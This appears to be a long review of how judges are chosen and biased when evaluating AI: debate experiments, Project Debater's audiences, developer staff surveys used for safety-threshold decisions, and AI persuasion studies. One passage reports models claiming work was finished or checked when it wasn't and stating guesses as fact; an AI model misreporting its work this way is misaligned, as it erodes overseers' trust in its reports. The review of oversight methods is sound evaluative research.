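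Replacing human judges with AI models would not remove the bias from judges' prior views. *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports that AI judges scored a bare assertion that agreed with their training higher than a well-made argument against it, even when told to judge only the rhetoric.

### Debating COVID-19 claims before divided judges

Judges can overrate arguments that fit their views and still reach the right answer, particularly if an opponent exposes the flaws in those arguments. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested this with judges chosen for their opinions. Rahman and colleagues used Prolific's filters to find English speakers in the United States who had said they were for or against COVID-19 vaccines, and 650 completed a survey. The team shortlisted 158 for clear, consistent answers and demographic balance, then dropped those who had rushed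 or given thin answers, which left 68.

Half of the 68 people held mainstream scientific views. The other half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block airborne particles less well than surgical masks. The researchers matched the claims to topics from each judge's survey. Each judge first marked a claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then went through three rounds with either two opposing AI debaters or a single AI adviser, and answered again. GPT-4o played every AI role and could cite both reliable sources and misinformation. The judges completed 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions, each lasting about 11 minutes.

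| Judges | Protocol | Correct before | Correct after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | +6.9 |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% | −7.5 |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% | +7.0 |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% | +5.0 |

Among mainstream judges, final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy (p < 0.01). Among sceptics it was 4.7 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.2). Rahman and colleagues conclude that debate helps mainstream judges most, but both groups gained 7 points from debate compared with their own first answers. Debate's advantage over consultancy was larger among mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate. Even this difference between the groups is uncertain, since a direct test of it was not significant (p = 0.13).

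Irving and Askell warned that debate might reward whichever side confirms a judge's bias. The sceptics' 7-point gain is evidence against that, at least for claims like these. But this is a mild test, because the two groups began with almost the same accuracy. A sceptical general outlook therefore did not make people much worse at judging specific claims about masks or antibodies.

The reported counts suggest that consultancy hurt mainstream judges but not sceptics because mainstream judges followed the adviser more often. When the adviser argued against a judge's first answer, mainstream judges switched to the adviser's side in 66% of sessions and sceptics in 52%. Among judges who were right at first and whose adviser argued for the wrong answer, 61% of mainstream judges and 39% of sceptics gave up the correct answer. Sceptics also more often dropped a wrong answer that the adviser had endorsed.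 They may have been warier of a confident adviser, but with 34 people in each group, a few individuals could produce much of this pattern.

Wariness helps when the adviser is wrong half the time, as it was here by design. Mainstream judges ended up right in 86% of the sessions with a truthful adviser and 29% of those with a misleading one. The figures for sceptics were 82% and 47%. If judges behaved the same way with a more reliable adviser, their accuracy would be:

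mainstream judges = 86% × c + 29% × (1 − c)

sceptical judges = 82% × c + 47% × (1 − c)

where c is the share of claims on which the adviser is right. Mainstream judges would overtake sceptics once c exceeded about 81%. Consultancy would also match the accuracy these judges reached with debate when c was about 74% for mainstream judges and 63% for sceptics. The 15.2-point advantage therefore describes judges facing an adviser that is as likely to mislead as to help. It says little about a chatbot that is usually right.

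Judges' confidence in their first answer seems to have mattered more than the group they belonged to. In debates, judges who started with a wrong answer corrected it 62% of the time if their confidence was low (40 or below), 50% if it was moderate and 33% if it was high (above 70). In consultancies, where judges heard from a single adviser, they corrected 42% of their high-confidence mistakes. Debate therefore did no better at changing firmly held wrong answers, though the difference could be due to chance. Its main benefit was that fewer judges were talked out of correct answers. Mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 9% of debates, compared with 23% of consultancies.

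Debate also improved the match between judges' confidence and their accuracy, while consultancy worsened it. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between stated confidence and the truth (lower is better), fell from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and rose from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy. Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25, so the judges did slightly worse than that before any argument and beat it only after debate.

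The two protocols had different judge pools, which weakens the comparison between them. All 68 people did the consultancies first, and the team then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges had therefore already practised the task. They knew little more about the claims at the outset (63.2% correct before debate, against 61.4% before consultancy), but they may have been better at weighing arguments. Comparing the protocols only among the 51 who did both would remove the effect of selection, but not the effect of practice.

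The gain from first to final answer in the debates doesn't depend on this comparison, but no control group reconsidered its answers without hearing arguments, so some of the 7-point gain may come from spending another 11 minutes on the question. The judges in Carro and colleagues' 2026 study also became more accurate through debate, although about half of them began with a false general belief.

In the NeurIPS 2025 version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, human judges also assessed claims about climate change. Debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two topics. The 10-point advantage was on COVID-19 claims, so the advantage on climate was presumably about 4 points. The choice of topic may therefore matter as much as the judges' beliefs.

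### Changing the mix of believers

The overall advantage of 10 points depends on how many judges of each kind took part. With m as the share of mainstream judges, the weighted average is:

advantage of debate over consultancy = m × 15.2 + (1 − m) × 4.7

A pool split evenly between mainstream judges and sceptics would average 0.5 × 15.2 + 0.5 × 4.7, or about 10 points. The average would be 13.1 points if 80% of the judges were mainstream and 6.8 if 80% were sceptics. A team that recruited whoever was available could report any of these numbers with the same debaters, claims and rules.

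Both groups improved on their first answers by 7 points, so the same calculation for that improvement gives 7 points whatever the mix of judges. The mix matters only for outcomes on which the groups differ, and here they differ in how they respond to a lone adviser.

These adjusted figures are also less precise than they look. The 10-point estimate has a margin of error of about 6 points, and the 13-point estimate about 7, assuming that sessions are independent. The true margins are wider because each judge contributed several sessions. Reweighting can correct a known imbalance between groups without reducing the uncertainty in each group's results.

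Reweighting also cannot account for groups that the study left out. Rahman and colleagues sought people with clear views on one side or the other. Someone who thinks the virus came from a laboratory but trusts vaccines fits neither group, and neither does someone who has never thought much about it. A survey could show how common such people are in the target population, but the study has no results for them to weight. The remaining judges were also unusually careful, since only about one in ten of those surveyed passed the screening for clear and thorough answers.

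### Scoring a live debate by swing

Researchers can choose judges with particular beliefs, but the organisers of a public debate have to work with whoever fills the hall. If they simply counted votes at the end, the more popular side would usually win. Many organisers therefore ask the audience to vote before and after the debate and score each side by its swing:

swing = share of votes after the debate − share of votes before it

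The side with the larger gain wins, even if most of the hall still disagrees with it.

This removes the popular side's head start but gives it a handicap. Suppose that 80 of 100 people support side A and 20 support side B. A can gain at most 20 points, while B can gain up to 80. If the two sides are equally persuasive and each wins over 10% of the other's supporters, A gains 2 people and loses 8. The second vote is 74 to 26, so B still wins by a swing of 6 points.

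With a as A's starting share, p as the fraction of B's supporters who switch to A, and q as the fraction of A's supporters who switch to B, the general formula is:

A's swing = p × (1 − a) − q × a

A's share rises only if p/q is greater than a/(1 − a). If 80% of the audience supports A at the start, A has to convert B's supporters at more than four times the rate at which B converts A's. If 50% supports A, A's rate only has to be higher than B's.

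Careless voting produces the same drift. If a tenth of each camp presses the wrong button in the second vote, the result again moves from 80–20 to 74–26 without anyone changing their mind. Undecided voters reduce the handicap because both sides can compete for them, but it takes many of them to remove it.

The two votes may also come from different people. Imagine 100 people who vote 60 to 40 for A before the debate. Nobody changes their mind, but 20 of A's supporters don't vote again. The second vote is 40 to 40, and B wins because its share rose from 40% to 50%. Organisers can avoid this error by linking each person's two votes and counting only people who cast both. But this wouldn't stop a partisan from voting for the other side first and then pretending to be converted.

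### Project Debater's audiences

Project Debater was an IBM system built to debate people aloud on topics it had not trained for. IBM first showed it publicly in June 2018, at its offices in San Francisco. The system faced two experienced Israeli debaters, arguing for subsidising space exploration against Noa Ovadia and for wider use of telemedicine against Dan Zafrir. The audience thought the people delivered their speeches better and the machine conveyed more information. In the telemedicine debate, the system also changed more minds than Zafrir did. However, the audience was so small that a few changed votes could decide the result, and everyone in it was IBM's guest.

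The better-known debate took place in February 2019 at Think, IBM's annual conference, before about 800 people. Project Debater argued that governments should subsidise preschools, and Harish Natarajan, a former finalist at the world university debating championships, argued against. Such conferences attract a company's customers, business partners, staff and invited press. Their ties to IBM might have made them kinder to its system, but they voted on the motion, and their prior beliefs about it clearly favoured Project Debater's side.

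| | Before | After | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| For subsidies (Project Debater) | 79% | 62% | −17 |
| Against subsidies (Natarajan) | 13% | 30% | +17 |
| Undecided | 8% | 8% | 0 |

Natarajan won under the debate's rules, and news coverage presented the result as a human victory over a machine. In a hall of 800, a change of 17 points is far too large to be sampling error, but it is very weak evidence of how persuasive Project Debater was.

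If the same people voted both times and the undecided voters stayed undecided, the totals fit several outcomes. The debaters could have been equally persuasive, each converting about 26% of the other's supporters, so that Natarajan gained about 20 points and lost 3. Project Debater could also have converted nobody while Natarajan converted 22% of its supporters. At the other extreme, Project Debater could have converted all of the 13% of voters who opposed its side while Natarajan converted 38% of its supporters. Only each person's two votes could show how many people moved in each direction.

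On these assumptions, the range is much narrower for Natarajan, who must have converted between 22% and 38% of the machine's initial supporters. When most of an audience starts on one side, its votes are a reasonably good test of the debater opposing that side but hardly test the other debater.

When asked which debater had done more to enrich their knowledge of the topic, 58% of the audience chose Project Debater and 20% chose Natarajan, a result IBM drew attention to. The machine therefore clearly won on this question despite losing on the swing in opinion. This question avoids the handicap of the swing, but it is more open to affiliation bias because the audience had to compare IBM's system directly with a visitor. Agreement with the motion could also have helped the machine, if people learn more from arguments they already agree with.

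In their 2021 *Nature* article on IBM's debating system, the company's researchers noted that a very uneven vote before the debate puts a heavier burden on the leading side, and that a large, impartial live audience is hard to assemble even once. They instead had crowd raters score speeches on dozens of motions.

To measure the debaters' ability, an organiser could split the audience at random between two halls and have the system and its opponent swap sides from one hall to the other. The halls would start with similar beliefs, so a difference in their final votes would reflect who had argued for which side. The organiser would still need many motions and several human opponents, since a debater may do well on preschools and badly on space exploration.

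*This House Debates AI* is closer to such a design. Llama 3.1 405B faced 20 experienced human debaters in 100 debates, and five independent raters assessed each debate without being told who the debaters were. The model won 51.2% of the verdicts, indistinguishable from an even contest, and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score. It did better than the people on clarity, confidence and formality, and about equally well on most measures of substance, including evidence and originality.

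The raters also recorded their stance before and after, and they tended to move towards the side they had named as the winner, whether it was the AI or the human. This suggests that changes of opinion are related to verdicts on debating skill, but it doesn't show that better arguments caused the changes. Raters who have just declared a winner may adjust their opinion to fit, and raters who are already moving towards a conclusion may be more impressed by the side arguing for it.

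Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and its near tie is a poor guide to current systems. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, AI moved opinions further than elite debaters did. The experiments also used a control group to separate persuasion from opinion changes that would have happened anyway, which isn't possible with only a live audience's votes before and after a debate.

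## Judges with ties to the developer

Some of the customers and staff who watched Project Debater may have hoped that IBM's machine would win, but little depended on their votes. AI developers also rely on judges with much closer ties. Their employees try out new models and report what they can do, and developers have used these reports to help decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards. Employees often know a model better than anyone outside the company, but they may have reasons to prefer one answer to another.

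### What counts as affiliation bias

The shift that a judge's tie to one of the parties causes can be written as a difference:

affiliation bias = average verdict with the tie − average verdict the same judges would give without it

The effect of a tie to the developer is the difference between the judgments a person would make with the tie and without it, given the same knowledge, skill and opinions. Nobody can observe a judge in both conditions, so the cleanest test is to give ties to some judges at random and compare them with the rest. Comparing a company's employees with outsiders isn't enough, because the two groups differ in much more than where they work.

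A developer's employees may judge its model differently from outsiders because they have more expertise. An engineer who has used the model for months may notice faults that an outsider would miss, or know how to get better work out of it. The engineer would give the same verdicts after leaving the company, because they come from knowledge. Employees may also share opinions that they already held when they joined, since people who expect AI to advance quickly are probably more likely to apply to an AI company.

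Affiliation bias is an effect of a judge's ties on their verdicts, and it can occur with or without a financial conflict of interest. An employee who owns shares in the company has such a conflict even if all their verdicts are fair, and loyalty to colleagues can bias a judge who has no money at stake.

Judges may also want to please whoever runs the study, which is different from being loyal to a developer. A crowdworker with no tie to any developer may still guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. When a company surveys its own staff, the experimenter is also the employer, so the two pressures are very hard to separate. If an outside organisation ran the survey and kept the answers confidential, employees would have less reason to please their employer but might be just as loyal.

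In unclear cases, it helps to ask whether the judge would reach a different verdict with the same knowledge and beliefs but ties to a rival company instead.

- *A paid contractor*: Developers hire contractors to compare model outputs, often through outside platforms. The pay is a tie, but it can bias a verdict only if the contractor knows or guesses who the client is and what the client wants. If both outputs come from the client's own models, loyalty to the client doesn't favour either of them.
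- *A customer at a company's conference*: Someone who has bought a product may want it to look good. But the customer probably bought it because they already thought well of it, and that earlier opinion is not affiliation bias.
- *An academic using free model credits*: Gratitude, or fear of losing the credits, could soften a verdict. The credits also make the academic more familiar with one company's model, which is a difference in knowledge. Equal credits from several companies would deal with both problems.
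- *A safety researcher who expects the model to fail*: This is a prior belief if the researcher expects the same of every company's models. Affiliation comes in if the researcher's employer or funder gains from findings of danger, and it then makes verdicts harsher.

Outside evaluators can also have ties to the developer. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it depended on the company for unpublished material, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic did not use the veto or remove anything, and the review was critical, but nobody can know what METR would have written without the tie. METR hopes to limit the company's control over future reviews to removing sensitive information.

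### Why a tie might change a verdict

A judge's ties to the developer can bias the verdict if the judge prefers one outcome, can tell which verdict would favour it, and has some discretion in scoring. This can happen even when the judge is trying to be fair.

An employee of an AI company may be biased in either direction. Pride in the product or shares in the company might make the employee want the model to look capable. But if the question is whether the model has a dangerous ability, the same employee might want it to look less capable, because a "yes" could delay the release. Safety-minded staff might instead report a danger on weak evidence, because missing a real one would be worse than a false alarm. So it isn't safe to assume that insiders always flatter their own product. Their biases won't necessarily cancel out either, because a survey may reach more people of one kind than the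 other.

Blinding is meant to keep judges from knowing which model they are judging, but it may work less well on insiders, who are more likely to recognize their own model's typical responses. It is impossible when a company asks its staff about a named model, and the staff may also know which answer would be most convenient for the company.

Strict scoring rules reduce judges' discretion. A judge who only checks whether a program passes its tests has little opportunity to favour the developer. But developers use human judgment largely where such tests are no longer enough, so they can't remove discretion without losing the judgment they need.

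A broader objection is that insiders know the system best, so their verdicts may be closer to the truth even if they are biased. This can be right, depending on how many judges there are. For the average of n independent judges:

expected squared error = bias² + spread² / n

where the spread is the standard deviation of individual verdicts. Suppose, as an invented example, that insiders estimate a model's success rate with a bias of 5 points and a spread of 10, while outsiders have no bias but a spread of 30. With 16 judges, the expected squared error is about 31 for insiders and 56 for outsiders, so the insiders are better. With 100 judges, it is 26 for insiders and 9 for outsiders. The two are equal at 32 judges. Asking more people reduces the effect of ignorance but not of a shared bias, and the insiders' answers alone can't reveal how large that bias is.

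### Forensic experts and the side that hired them

The best direct measurement of affiliation bias comes from outside AI. Lawyers choose their own expert witnesses, so opposing experts can disagree in court for several reasons. *Adversarial Bias Among Forensic Psychologists* (2013), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, lists the hired gun, the expert who unconsciously tries to be a good member of the team, and the outlier whose unusual views happen to suit the client. Only the first two show affiliation bias, because the outlier already held those views.

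In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues assigned experts to sides at random, rather than letting lawyers choose them. They recruited practising forensic psychologists and psychiatrists by offering free training, then paid 108 of them to assess the same offenders from case files. The researchers led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

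The experts scored four offenders from real past cases using two standard tools. The Psychopathy Checklist requires judgments about traits such as lack of remorse. The Static-99R, which estimates the risk of another sexual offence, relies more on facts such as age and previous convictions.

Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would then score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The differences were larger on the checklist than on the Static-99R, which supports the premise about discretion. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence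 Is Flawed* makes a related point, since flawed evidence leaves an expert more to interpret.

Many of these experts were probably unaware of the bias. Murrie said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* that most expert witnesses believe they do their job objectively.

The experiment compared two groups with opposite ties, so the gap between them combines any upward shift on the prosecution side with any downward shift on the defence side. If the two shifts were equal, each would be about 0.4 standard deviations in the most affected case. A third group of experts with ties to neither side would have shown how much each shift contributed to the gap.

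The closest AI parallel to a hired forensic expert is a contractor who knows which company is paying and which outputs are that company's. Murrie and colleagues found that even a single paid job can influence trained professionals. Employees have longer and closer ties to the developer, but no opposing side has hired its own experts, and it is often unclear which answer the employer wants. So neither the size nor the direction of the forensic effect can be assumed to hold in staff surveys.

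### Company-sponsored drug trials

Medicine has much more evidence on company ties, but none of it isolates the effect of a judge's ties. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies with other funding. The sponsored studies reported favourable results on effectiveness 1.27 times as often (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and drew favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies had favourable conclusions, about 67% of the sponsored ones would.

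Companies choose which products to test and which questions to ask, and they may test their most promising products. TranspariMED (2017), which summarised the review, lists question framing and selective reporting of good results among the ways sponsors can influence the outcome. The ratio of 1.34 therefore reflects much more than biased judgment and can't be used to estimate affiliation bias among people who judge AI.

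In sponsored studies, the conclusions matched the study's own results less often, at 0.83 times the rate in other studies (0.70 to 0.98). Only six papers measured this, but it is more relevant here because it is closer to a test of judgment. The researchers already have the data and are deciding how to interpret them. Lundh and colleagues also found that the standard checks for flaws in a study's design did not explain the more favourable outcomes in sponsored studies. An AI evaluation could therefore pass similar checks and still have a problem in how the developer chose or interpreted the evidence.

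### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

Anthropic has repeatedly asked its staff whether a new model could do a researcher's job. Under its safety policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, the company had to explain how it had reduced the risks from a model pursuing its own goals. The company published the survey results in its system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safety tests.

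| Model | Staff asked | First answers about replacing an entry-level researcher | Follow-up | Weight in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 18, mostly recruited from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code | 2 called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats; none thought it crossed the threshold | None reported | One part of the evidence |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16, from a wider range of roles | 2 said already possible, 3 likely within three months, 11 unlikely | Anthropic contacted the 5 who had not said "unlikely" | Main basis |
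| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 18 | 1 said already possible, 4 gave it a 50% chance within three months | None | Less than one official's overall judgment |

For Opus 4.5, the participants spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks and kept notes. Anthropic had set a rule that the survey would count as evidence against the model having reached the threshold if fewer than half the participants thought it could completely automate a junior researcher's work and their median estimate of the productivity gain was below a factor of three. Such a rule limits the company's discretion, but this one was lenient, because the first condition would still have been met if eight of the 18 participants had said the model could replace a junior researcher.

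Anthropic changed the survey for Opus 4.6. The new survey asked whether there was a more than 50% chance that improvements to the model's tools and software could make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. It also included more people who were not heavy users. Anthropic explained that heavy users' work may be unusually easy to automate. However, people who have hardly used a model can't have an informed opinion of it. This survey had no rule set in advance.

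Several of the five people who thought replacement was possible or likely had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. The published result was that none of the 16 believed the model could become a replacement within three months.

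METR found that this was inaccurate because one of the five had never directly answered the question. In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up, and one gave no direct answer. METR dropped this criticism from an updated version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording, but METR (2026) recommends the original version to readers.

Checking inconsistent answers is reasonable, but checking only one side can bias the result even if nobody feels pressure. Suppose 4 of 16 people really think replacement is likely, and misunderstandings lead two people on each side to give the wrong answer. The first count is still 4 because the mistakes cancel out. If the company then contacts only the 4 who said "likely", the count falls to 2, because it corrects their two mistakes but does not contact the two people who mistakenly said "unlikely". Contacting everyone,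 or a random sample from each side, would avoid this.

METR considered the follow-up a minor problem. It saw only summaries of the conversations but had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed people hard. METR was more concerned that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Fifteen people who each thought the chance was 40% would all have chosen it, and a 40% chance would be far too high to call the risk very low. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1% or letting people give any percentage.

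The survey's wording also made clear which answer would simplify matters for the company. Its title referred to the safety level in question, and its introduction described the survey as one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The table containing the key question covered abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought this could lead people to understate what the model could do. But Anthropic had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report whatever the survey found, so the staff had less reason to avoid a "yes".

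The blogger thezvi wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that he was alarmed that Anthropic had released the model on the basis of an employee survey. He still thought the release was probably justified, and that other developers' procedures were worse.

Similar shares of staff first gave high answers for Opus 4.6 (31%) and Mythos Preview (28%). The published results, none of 16 and 5 of 18, make opinion seem to change sharply because Anthropic followed up on the Opus 4.6 answers but not the Mythos Preview ones. It questioned only the people who had given high answers, and the number fell. Anthropic suspected that following up on the Mythos Preview answers would also have lowered the number, but talking to the other 13 people as well might have moved some answers up.

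By then, Anthropic had come to rely mostly on the judgment of its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of applying its safety policy, rather than on the survey. The officer had talked to employees and observed their work, so this judgment could draw on far more information than 18 survey answers. But it is harder for outsiders to check, and Anthropic acknowledged that its basis was difficult to explain. The officer was also an insider with a senior role in the release decision.

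Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 again gave most weight to the experience of staff who had used the model in their daily work. To support this judgment, the company examined 886 of these uses with Claude's help. In 41 of them the model had stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it had reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't. Examples like these are easier to assess than an opinion, because readers can see what went wrong. But to judge whether a model could replace a researcher, readers would also need examples of researchers' own failures.

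By September, Anthropic had more evidence that did not depend on staff opinion. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes results from an internal test in which the model must find the causes of problems that the company's engineers once solved. Anthropic expects a full replacement for its researchers to score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that. Daily use by staff was still the most important factor.

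METR also assessed Mythos 5.1 before its release and tentatively concluded that the model was not capable enough to fully automate AI research or drastically speed it up. METR ran a few tests of its own, but its main sources included benchmark scores, questionnaire answers and an employee interview, all provided by Anthropic. An outside reviewer can therefore depend on insiders for much of its evidence. METR could partly check what it was told, because the model did relatively badly on METR's two tests of open-ended judgment and the employee had described a similar weakness.

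### Felt and measured speed-up

Even staff with no bias towards their employer may misjudge how much AI helps them. The 16 respondents for Opus 4.6 estimated that it raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 staff about Mythos Preview, and their median estimate was that it quadrupled their output. According to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower.

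In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR compared programmers' estimates of how AI affected their speed with measured times. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI.

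| | Effect of AI on time taken |
|---|---|
| Predicted by economists | −39% |
| Predicted by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Predicted by the programmers | −24% |
| Estimated by the programmers afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The programmers in METR's study knew the projects and did the work, and their predictions were closer to the truth than those of the outside experts, but they were still wrong about whether AI helped or slowed them down. They were open-source programmers, not employees of the company whose AI they were using, so the study is evidence of ordinary misjudgment and not of affiliation bias. A survey of a developer's own staff could be distorted by both.

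The size of the slowdown is less certain than the fact that the programmers overestimated how much time AI saved them. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, estimates the slowdown at 19%, 24% or 34%, depending on how one averages the tasks and whether one adjusts for differences between them. A more cautious method for such a small sample gives the 19% estimate a 95% confidence interval from a 0.2% reduction in time to a 41.6% increase. Even at the lower end of that interval, AI would have saved almost no time, while the programmers believed it had saved a fifth.

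The first trial tested tools from early 2025, and its estimate of their effect on speed is out of date. In METR's follow-up in late 2025, nine returning programmers took 18% or 25% less time with AI, depending on the calculation, though METR warned that selection may have affected the results. The first trial is still relevant because it showed how badly people can judge their own speed.

The programmers thought they had saved 20% of their time, which would mean working 1.25 times as fast. Their measured speed was 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated it by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff had made the same error, an estimate of 4 times would correspond to a true figure of about 2.7. This only illustrates how much an error of this size would matter, since there is no particular reason to expect the same error with a much stronger model and different work.

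It is also unclear what the staff meant by four times. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, objects in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that Anthropic published almost no details of the survey. People might produce four times as much by having AI do low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped, which would be much less useful than doing all their existing work four times as fast. Redwood's rough, low-confidence guess was that AI was as useful as making all employees work 1.55 times as fast.

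The difference matters because Redwood uses the estimate to work out how much AI is accelerating its own development:

speed of AI progress = 2/3 × s^0.55 + 1/3

where s is the factor by which AI speeds up employees' work and 1 is the speed without AI help. The exponent reflects the fact that research also needs computing power, and the final third is the share of progress that comes from larger training runs. With s at 4, progress would be about 1.75 times as fast, close to the doubling that Anthropic treats as a danger threshold. With s at 1.55, it would be about 1.2 times as fast. A company could therefore be near the threshold or far from it, depending on what its staff understood by the question.

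Redwood Research would rather hear from employees who have thought carefully about the question than from an unbiased sample of employees, and it does not conclude that outsiders should replace the staff. It suggests that a third party run the surveys. They would still draw on the insiders' knowledge, but the employer would not control the wording, the follow-up or the publication of results.

METR cited its trial as a reason to doubt that Anthropic's staff could give well-calibrated answers about Opus 4.6. But if people tend to overrate how much AI helps them and still say it couldn't replace a junior colleague, their "no" is more convincing. However, judging one's own past speed is a different task from predicting what a model could do after three months of improvements to its tools, and people who overestimate how much AI has sped them up may still underestimate what the model could do.

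### Assigning affiliation at random

Anthropic's surveys and METR's trial did not vary affiliation at random, and neither did the debate, persuasion and writing experiments by Khan, Rahman, Hackenburg, Chakrabarty and their colleagues. Therefore, none of these studies estimates how much a tie to a developer, by itself, changes a person's verdict on AI output.

A version of the forensic experiment would be fairly easy to run with contractors. Researchers could tell one group that company A had hired them, another that company B had, and a third nothing about the client. All three groups would compare the same pairs of labelled outputs, one from each company. The difference between the company A group's verdicts and the third group's would be the bias from a tie to company A. If some of the questions had known answers, the researchers could also check whether the tie made verdicts less accurate.

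As a rule of thumb, a comparison of two groups needs about 16/d² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations. That means about 22 people per group for a difference as large as the largest effect in the forensic study, 64 for 0.5 standard deviations, and 400 for 0.2.

A company can't assign jobs at random, but it could vary what it tells its employees. It could tell half of them that a survey is meant to rule out a dangerous ability, and give the other half neutral wording. With 16 people, the company could reliably detect only a very large effect, about 1.4 standard deviations or more. The 130 people in Anthropic's productivity poll would be enough to detect an effect of 0.5 standard deviations.

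## Who is recruited in AI persuasion studies

Persuasion studies recruit up to three groups of people. The recipients are those whose attitudes or behaviour the researchers measure. Many studies also recruit human persuaders to compare with the AI. Some use outside raters, who read and score exchanges between other people.

The choice of participants for each group can change a study's main result. An AI that easily beats randomly chosen members of the public may have a much smaller lead over trained debaters. Recipients who already agree with the AI can't move much further towards its position, and raters may praise an argument that doesn't change their own opinion.

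### Whom the AI has to beat

Hackenburg and colleagues provide the best evidence on the choice of human persuaders, because they compared AI systems with several classes of people on the same platform. In the first three of their four experiments, recipients discussed one of ten UK policy stances for a median of 14 minutes. AI moved their agreement by about 12.9 points out of 100 compared with the control group.

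| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | Attitude shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | UK-representative Prolific sample, no preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Top performers among 1,154 people in a four-round tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Median of about 10,000 career conversations; saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
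| 56 elite debaters | At least semi-finalists at a major international competition; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

AI was about 2.7 times as persuasive as the random laypeople and 1.6 times as persuasive as the elite debaters. Some earlier studies recruited only ordinary crowdworkers as persuaders, and the same choice here would have yielded only the 2.7 figure.

The human groups differed in pay and preparation as well as skill. Random laypeople earned £12 an hour, plus £10 if they finished in the top tenth. The debaters, who included four world champions, earned £30 an hour, competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and received a bonus for each conversation based on how they did against the AI. They also chose the ten issues. Better-paid and better-prepared laypeople might have closed part of the gap with the debaters. But Hackenburg and colleagues wanted to give people the best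 possible chance, and given the debaters' pay and choice of issues, they probably didn't lose to the AI for lack of effort.

The team also estimated a separate effect for each of 275 persuaders, and none matched the AI. This matters because a group average can conceal a few people who are as persuasive as the AI. The most persuasive individual, a debater, moved recipients by 9.9 points. The team adjusted each person's estimate towards the group average, because about 18 conversations per debater is too few to judge anyone precisely. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 results (some debaters had two) were significantly above the AI's. About 16 would have been above it by chance if everyone had been exactly as persuasive as the AI.

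Forty-three of the debaters returned for a second experiment after about eight hours with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the recipient, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made about 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their effect rose by about 1 point to 9.7 points, but that increase could easily be chance. The gap between them and the AI, measured within each experiment, shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1.

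### Slowing the AI down

The debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to reply. The AI wrote 294 words and replied in under a second. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues also tested an AI that was made to write about 55 words per message and take about 92 seconds to reply. Its effect was the same as that of the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). This implies that it would still have been clearly more persuasive than the random laypeople.

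The limits cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the average number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. The researchers infer that AI is more persuasive because it supplies more information, whether or not it is true. This is plausible, but the experiment shortened and delayed the messages at the same time, so we can't tell how much each change mattered.

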